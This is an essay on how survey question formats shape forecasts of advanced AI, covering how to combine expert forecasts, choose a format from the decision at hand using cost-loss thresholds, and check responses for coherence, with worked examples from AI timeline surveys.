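Both panels have a median of 80% in the first column and 50% in the second, so multiplying the medians gives 40% for each. But the median overall chance is 25% in panel A and 50% in panel B. It is safer to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute has the individual answers and could publish that figure, but until it does, 2057 is a rough guess.

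Dreksler and colleagues separately asked for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, which allows a similar correction. Suppose the fixed-probabilities respondents, who had no "never" option, answered as if AI will certainly have subjective experience at some point. The researchers' 90% by 2100 must then be multiplied by the 90% chance that it ever happens, which gives 81%. The fixed-years half said 70%, so the gap between the formats shrinks from 20 points to 11. For the public, 90% by 2075 becomes about 68%, and the fixed-years half said 60% by 2100. These calculations also multiply medians, so they carry the same risk.

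Combining forecasts requires as much care with the event's definition as with the arithmetic. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines artificial general intelligence by comparison with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote defines it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Several headline forecasts of very advanced AI appeared within three weeks in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's new dates for two milestones. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of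 Google DeepMind, and summarizes their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
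| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) that produces AIs more competent than any human expert | Around 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Two of these numbers can go on one curve only if the same forecaster gave them at about the same time, for the same event under the same conditions, and no two rows meet all these requirements.

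Erdil's forecasts of a 20% chance of an explosion by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040 are the easiest pair to mistake for two points on one cumulative distribution. They are for different events. Full automation could arrive gradually, without an explosion, and AIs that outthink every expert might still need years to get robots into kitchens and building sites. The two forecasts can still be combined by assuming that an explosion before 2029 would certainly bring full automation by 2040. Then 20 of the 50 percentage points come from cases with an early explosion, and the other 30 must come from the 80% of cases without one. The chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases is 30 / 80, or about 38%. It is higher if an early explosion might not lead to full automation by then.

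Even the 20% is less exact than it looks. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10% to 20% "over the next three years", which runs to late 2029. The forecast was for a software-only singularity, in which AI makes AI research far more productive without extra computing power. At a constant rate, 10% to 20% over three years corresponds to about 7% to 14% by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project's two milestones, AI that beats top experts at AI research and AI that beats them at virtually all tasks, belong on one chart as two curves. An AI that met the second milestone would presumably also meet the first, so the second curve should never rise above the first. For example, an author who gives the second a 65% chance before 2028 should give the first at least 65%.

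A third milestone from the same group shows why the date of a forecast matters. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This forecast and November's were made about seven months apart, so comparing them can make it look as if Kokotajlo expects AI to replace researchers before programmers. Between the two, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, an estimate that Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single reason for their new dates.

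We can't place Sentinel's "about 2028" on a curve without knowing whether it is a median and what counts as superhuman. A year given without explanation is often the most likely year, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

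Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with *AI 2027*, a scenario named after their most likely year. They later added a note explaining that their medians had been somewhat later. In a follow-up post, copied on the Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Such a comparison could make a forecast appear to have shifted by three years even if none of its probabilities had changed.

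### Writing the forecast down

Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and never the median alone. This is good advice, because readers take a single year as a prediction rather than as part of a range. Adamczewski's shortest wording says that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This is too simple, because it omits the 20% chance of an earlier date, which many readers will care about most, and the fact that the range holds only 60% of the probability.

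For the HLMI question, a fuller version would be:

In October 2023, 1,714 AI researchers forecast when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The forecast from those who named years was a 50% chance by 2040, while the forecast from those who gave probabilities was a 50% chance by 2057. Another 774 researchers forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

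This takes about 75 words and states who answered, what event they forecast, and how much the wording changed the result. A note underneath should explain that the line is a mean of probabilities from fitted gamma curves, with the two formats weighted equally. If there is room for only one sentence, it should include both 50% dates, 2047 and 2116.

A report should state a forecast's conditions in the same sentence as its number. "Likely in 2027" and "likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down" are different forecasts, and a reader deciding whether to support a slowdown needs the second. A forecast of votes should also be reported as a forecast of votes, which titotal had to point out about LEAP's 23%.

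Publishing the individual answers, with names removed, lets readers apply other methods. Adamczewski could do the reanalysis only because the answers were available, and has released the code. The earlier analysis used notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order.

Old forecasts should be reported in the past tense. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The ESPAI answers were collected before those 18 months, so a report should say what researchers "expected", because "expect" would be a guess about what the same people would say now.

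## Choosing a format for a decision

Someone who has to act on a forecast usually needs one number from it. The consequences of acting and of not acting determine which number they need, and that determines which question to ask.

### The number a decision needs

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model for choices between acting and not acting by a deadline. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) describes a person who can pay C for protection against an event that would otherwise cost L. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and going without it costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C / L.

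Protection rarely prevents the whole loss, so L should be only the part it would prevent. Suppose a country would lose $30 billion if HLMI arrived within 20 years while it was unprepared, and a $4 billion program would prevent $10 billion of that loss. The threshold is 4 / 10 = 40%, not 4 / 30 = 13%.

Deciding how much of something to provide is a series of these yes/no choices, one for each extra unit. Suppose a government wants to train people to use generative AI, and measures its training capacity by the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Each percentage point of capacity costs $10 million, and each point of unmet need costs $40 million. Another point is worth adding as long as the chance of needing it is above 10 / 40 = 25%. The government should therefore build up to the 75% quantile, the level that need has a 75% chance of staying below. In general, the best size is the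 1 − C / L quantile, where C and L are now costs per unit. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 18% for this share but a 75% quantile of 28%, so a government that planned for the median would build 10 points too little.

Choosing when to start a project that has to be ready before an event requires the date curve and the project's lead time. If each year of being ready too early costs a, and each year of being late costs b, the best date to be ready is the a / (a + b) quantile of the event's date. Suppose a safety standard for HLMI takes eight years to develop, costs $1 million a year to maintain once finished, and costs $9 million for each year it is late. It should be ready on the date by which HLMI is 10% likely, so work has to start eight years before that. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents given fixed probabilities put that date at 2028, so work should have started in 2020. Respondents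 given fixed years put it at 2033, so work could wait until 2025.

Other projects are worth nothing if the event comes first, so the useful number is the chance that it comes within the lead time. For HLMI and a ten-year project, that chance was 10% in the fixed-years half and about 23% in the fixed-probabilities half, using a straight line between the latter's 10% and 50% points. The project keeps 90% of its expected value under the first forecast and 77% under the second. If it was twice as good as the next best option, it is still clearly better under either forecast.

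### When the format reverses the decision

The $4 billion program is different because its 40% threshold falls between the two survey halves' answers for HLMI within 20 years.

| | Chance of HLMI within 20 years | Average loss avoided | Program cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities half | 50% | $5 billion | $4 billion | Act |
| Fixed-years half | 30% | $3 billion | $4 billion | Wait |

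Restating the forecasts as dates doesn't help, because the difference comes from how people answered the two question formats. With straight lines between the medians, HLMI becomes 40% likely after about 16 years in the fixed-probabilities half and after 30 years in the fixed-years half, so the 20-year deadline still separates them. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that the restatement can't change the decision, since the probability of an event by the deadline is above the threshold exactly when the matching quantile falls before the deadline.

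The average of the two answers is 40%, exactly on the threshold, so acting and waiting are equally good. If each format has an even chance of being the accurate one, a government that knew which it was would act only if the fixed-probabilities answer was right. It would gain $1 billion in that case, or $500 million on average. That is the most it should pay for better evidence about the two formats, and it is far more than a survey costs.

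The college graduates' two median answers for extinction caused by AI, 2% in percentages and 1 in 30 million in odds, can also reverse a decision. Suppose a $10 billion program would cut this risk by a tenth, and the government is willing to pay up to $10 million to save a life. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now:

| | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 160 million | 267 |
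| Expected lives saved by the program | 16 million | 27 |
| Cost per life saved | $625 | $375 million |

The program is worth funding if the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. The percentage answer is 16,000 times higher than that threshold, and the odds answer is 37 times lower. The two answers lead to opposite decisions at any program price between $267 million and $160 trillion.

Question format matters much less for some decisions about the same risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends comparing policies by how much they reduce a risk in absolute terms per dollar, since halving a 1 in 1,000 threat does more good than halving a 1 in 100,000 threat. If a change of format shrinks every risk estimate by a similar factor, the ranking of the policies stays the same. AI's share of the total extinction risk in the graduates' answers hardly changed with the format, so those answers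 are more useful for dividing a fixed budget among risks than for deciding how large the budget should be.

### A procedure

1. State the decision and its threshold. This comes before any question, because the threshold shows which probability, quantile or date the survey has to deliver. The costs set the threshold, and forecasters should have no part in it. Karger and colleagues want any extra caution about underestimating a risk to enter after the forecasts arrive, when policymakers weigh them. If policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, the researchers would rather educate the policymakers than inflate the forecasts. It also seems wise not to tell respondents the threshold, since anyone with a stake in the decision would know which answer to give.

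2. Define the event that causes the loss. HLMI is a question of feasibility, but a country loses tax revenue or jobs only when employers adopt the machines, so a real survey for the $4 billion program should ask about adoption. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organizers refined new questions through several rounds of spoken interviews with computer science graduate students and others. Votes need the same care. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reused LEAP's three scenarios for AI progress but asked for the probability that an expert panel would choose each one most often. Economists gave "rapid" 14% on average, which doesn't conflict with the 23% share of the vote that LEAP's experts expected.

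3. Choose the main format from the decision. A yes/no choice needs the probability at the deadline, a choice of size needs the quantile set by the costs, and a project needs the date at its own target probability. Asking for that number directly spares the analyst from fitting a curve to get it. The experiments don't give a strong reason to overrule this. Zhu and colleagues found quantiles more reliable than bins for identifying good forecasters, while Abbas and colleagues found a small advantage in accuracy for judging probabilities.

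4. Give a second format to a random half. The simplest one turns the same question around. Half the respondents give the probability of the event by 2043, and the other half give the year by which it is 40% likely. Anyone who answers 40% or more, or 2043 or earlier, counts as a vote to act, so the halves can be compared without fitting any curves. If 60% of one half and 40% of the other vote to act, a survey with about 95 people in each half has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

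5. Offer "never". Without that option, an analyst can mistake a date that assumes the event for an overall forecast. On LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence, a government with a 45% threshold would act on the 50% chance by 2050, which assumes that it arrives, but should wait, because the overall chance is about 40%. Asking first whether the event will ever happen, and then when, keeps the two apart.

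6. Put years, bins and examples on both sides of the threshold. People take cues from the points on offer, so a list that stops short of the threshold can push their answers to one side of it. For dates, the deadline itself should be one of the years. For tiny risks, the examples should include some that are rarer than the threshold and some that are more common. Karger and colleagues would avoid fixed bins and let forecasters choose their own cut-offs, for example by naming the death toll that has only a 1% chance of occurring.

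7. Check coherence and let respondents revise. A contradiction may be a typing error, a misunderstanding or a belief that the person hasn't thought through, and only the respondent can say which.

8. Score whatever resolves. The rule "act above C / L" assumes that events given a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. If the record shows that AI milestones given a 25% chance have happened 40% of the time, someone with a 40% threshold should act at 25%. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give the general version, which is to act once the observed frequency behind a forecast reaches C / L. A survey should therefore include questions that resolve before the decision is due for review.

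9. Report the gap between formats as an uncertainty of its own, in the units of the decision. A bigger sample narrows the confidence interval around each half's answer but doesn't bring the halves together.

The bins in step 6 allow a neater solution when the threshold isn't tiny. Suppose people's stated probabilities mix their real beliefs with an equal split across the bins, as in the model used earlier for benchmark scores. If the share of bins that cover the event equals the threshold, the equal split pulls everyone toward the threshold but never across it. With p for the belief, w for the weight on the equal split and α for the threshold,

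stated probability − α = (1 − w) × (p − α),

which always has the same sign as p − α. For a 40% threshold, that means five bins, two of them covering the event. Someone who believes 35% and has w = 30% then states 36.5% and correctly waits. If four of six bins covered the event, the same person would state 44.5% and appear to favor acting. The result depends on the model, but it costs nothing to follow.

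Forecasts of rare events also need a different scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.38% chance, another gives it 1 in 30 million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.992 and 1.000, although the second forecaster was far more wrong. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which would be −5.6 for the first forecaster and −17.2 for the second. A forecaster who gave zero to an event that happened would score minus infinity, which no other forecasts could offset, so the form should warn people before they enter a zero.

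The steps differ in how well the evidence supports them.

| Step | What it rests on | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | Arithmetic, with judgment about the costs | Every plausible answer leads to the same action |
| 2. Event | Judgment and experience with pilot interviews | Pilot respondents restate the question in different ways |
| 3. Main format | Arithmetic; experiments on reliability and accuracy point in different directions | The number needed comes from a fitted curve, far from any answer |
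| 4. Split ballot | Experiments: randomized surveys repeatedly found format gaps for HLMI | People saw both formats before giving their first answer |
| 5. "Never" | Logic, and one survey in which many people gave "never" a substantial chance | Some dates are thousands of years away |
| 6. Points offered | Experiments on bins and anchors; the two-of-five rule is derived from a model | Answers pile up at the lowest or highest option |
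| 7. Coherence | Judgment; a before-and-after comparison without a control group | Revisions all move toward the group's average |
| 8. Scoring | Arithmetic; judgment about which short-term questions are relevant | The misses are nearly all in one direction |
| 9. Reporting the gap | Judgment | Readers quote one format's answer as the survey's result |

### Coherence checks in a survey of economists

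The survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues is a good example of step 7. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed people about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. After removing experts who didn't meet their selection criteria, they had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave a probability for each of the three AI scenarios, a forecast of each economic outcome under each scenario, and an unconditional forecast that took all the possibilities into account. These answers constrain each other, so the team could check them for contradictions.

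One check compared each person's unconditional forecast with the average of their three scenario forecasts, weighted by their own probabilities. Participants gave medians, so the two figures can differ even when the forecasts are consistent. For example, if someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance with 8% growth, and everything else a 60% chance with 2% growth, the weighted average is 4.4%. If growth without rapid progress would typically land within 0.6 points of 2%, this person's overall median is only about 2.6%, because more than half of the probability is on low growth. The check therefore has to be loose, but the published formula is very loose. It flags a forecast only if the two figures differ by more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth passes unless the weighted average is growth above 15% or a contraction of more than 10% a year.

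A stricter check is that the unconditional median must lie within the range of the three scenario medians, because the scenarios are meant to cover every possibility. Under each scenario, the chance of a result below the lowest of these medians is at most 50%, so it is also at most 50% overall, whatever probabilities the person gives the scenarios. The same argument applies to results above the highest median. For example, a median forecast of 2% growth overall contradicts medians of 2.5%, 3% and 4% under the scenarios.

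The remaining checks were for answers that were unusual but could be sincere. The team flagged forecasts that didn't rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress, changed direction between 2030 and 2050, or fell outside wide limits, such as −2% to 30% for annual growth. They also flagged people who expected AI to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of participants. Finally, they checked that unemployment and the shares of workers in different sectors didn't add up to more than 100%.

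The researchers then emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers they had flagged, describing the check and listing those answers. They told people that they didn't have to change answers that reflected their real beliefs, and offered another $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review. Afterwards they discarded forecasts only for failing the strict check. They didn't contact members of the public, so those who failed that check had no chance to correct their forecasts before they were discarded.

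| Group | In the final sample | Left in the analysis of growth | Median 2030 growth forecast under rapid progress, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 3.5% → 3.3% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 4.0% → 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 3.9% → 3.7% |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 3.8% → 3.5% |

Discarding incoherent answers removed 35% of the public but only 8% of the groups that the team had emailed with a chance to revise. That chance probably explains some of the difference, but the emailed groups were also better paid and more used to forecasting, and the team didn't assign the emails at random. Discarding these answers had a small effect on the results. Unconditional forecasts for 2030 moved by no more than 0.1 points. Forecasts under rapid progress fell by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, but they fell in every group, so discarding incoherent answers isn't entirely neutral.

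Survey designers should be careful about copying the practice of telling people that 85% of participants disagree with them about a direction. Unlike pointing out that someone's numbers contradict each other, this could nudge a well-informed dissenter toward the majority. It would be safer to send back only the logical contradictions and ask people to explain unusual answers.

Checks like these can't detect a format effect, because people can be coherent within the one format they saw. After everyone has answered, a survey on dates could show people their answers in the other format and let them revise. Someone who gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2043 and 50% by 2063 would see that their answers imply a 40% chance by about 2053. The analyst should keep the original answers, since only they give a clean comparison between the random halves. If the two halves' answers converge after revision, the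 original gap came largely from how people expressed their beliefs. If they stay apart, the format probably changed what people thought about, and seeing the numbers in another form wasn't enough to undo that.

### Objections

A survey can use several formats without tiring respondents if each person sees only one. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one date format and four of the 39 tasks, and still got around 250 estimates per task. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey seem to have finished it. A split ballot leaves fewer people in each half, but combining the halves removes most of that disadvantage.

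Fatigue is a better argument against asking everyone every question. The survey of economists took eight hours on average. The team paid its experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts it contacted completed the survey. Length can't be the only reason for a 3% completion rate, but a survey that long has no room for a second set of questions in another format. Revising answers is also extra work, so the check on dates should go only to people whose answers are relevant to the decision.

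Averaging the formats is harder to defend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, averaged the two because it found no clear guidance on which was more accurate. There is also a small mathematical argument for averaging. If two formats give probabilities a and b, the Brier score of their average is always better (lower) than the average of their two scores, by (a − b)² / 4. For 50% and 30%, the improvement is 0.01. If HLMI arrives, for example, the two answers score 0.25 and 0.49, which average 0.37, while 40% scores 0.36. So averaging does better than picking a format at random would on average, whether or not HLMI arrives. It doesn't beat picking the better format, so anyone with evidence about which is better should use that format.

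The argument for averaging is weak when the answers differ by a factor of 600,000. The average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, just half the larger answer, and the improvement in Brier score is 0.0001. The $10 billion program would also pass by a wide margin at 1%, even though it fails under one of the two formats. Here the money is better spent finding out which feature of the odds question lowered the answers.

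Decision-makers often ask for one number because they have one choice to make, and they should get one. If nobody has evidence in favor of either format, the number for HLMI within 20 years is 40%, the equal-weight average. But 40% alone hides that the choice is a toss-up, and a minister may think the survey has settled something. One more sentence can give the gap between formats, in money instead of probability: the program is worth funding under both formats if it costs less than $3 billion, and under neither if it costs more than $5 billion. A minister whose program costs $2 billion can ignore the difference between the formats.
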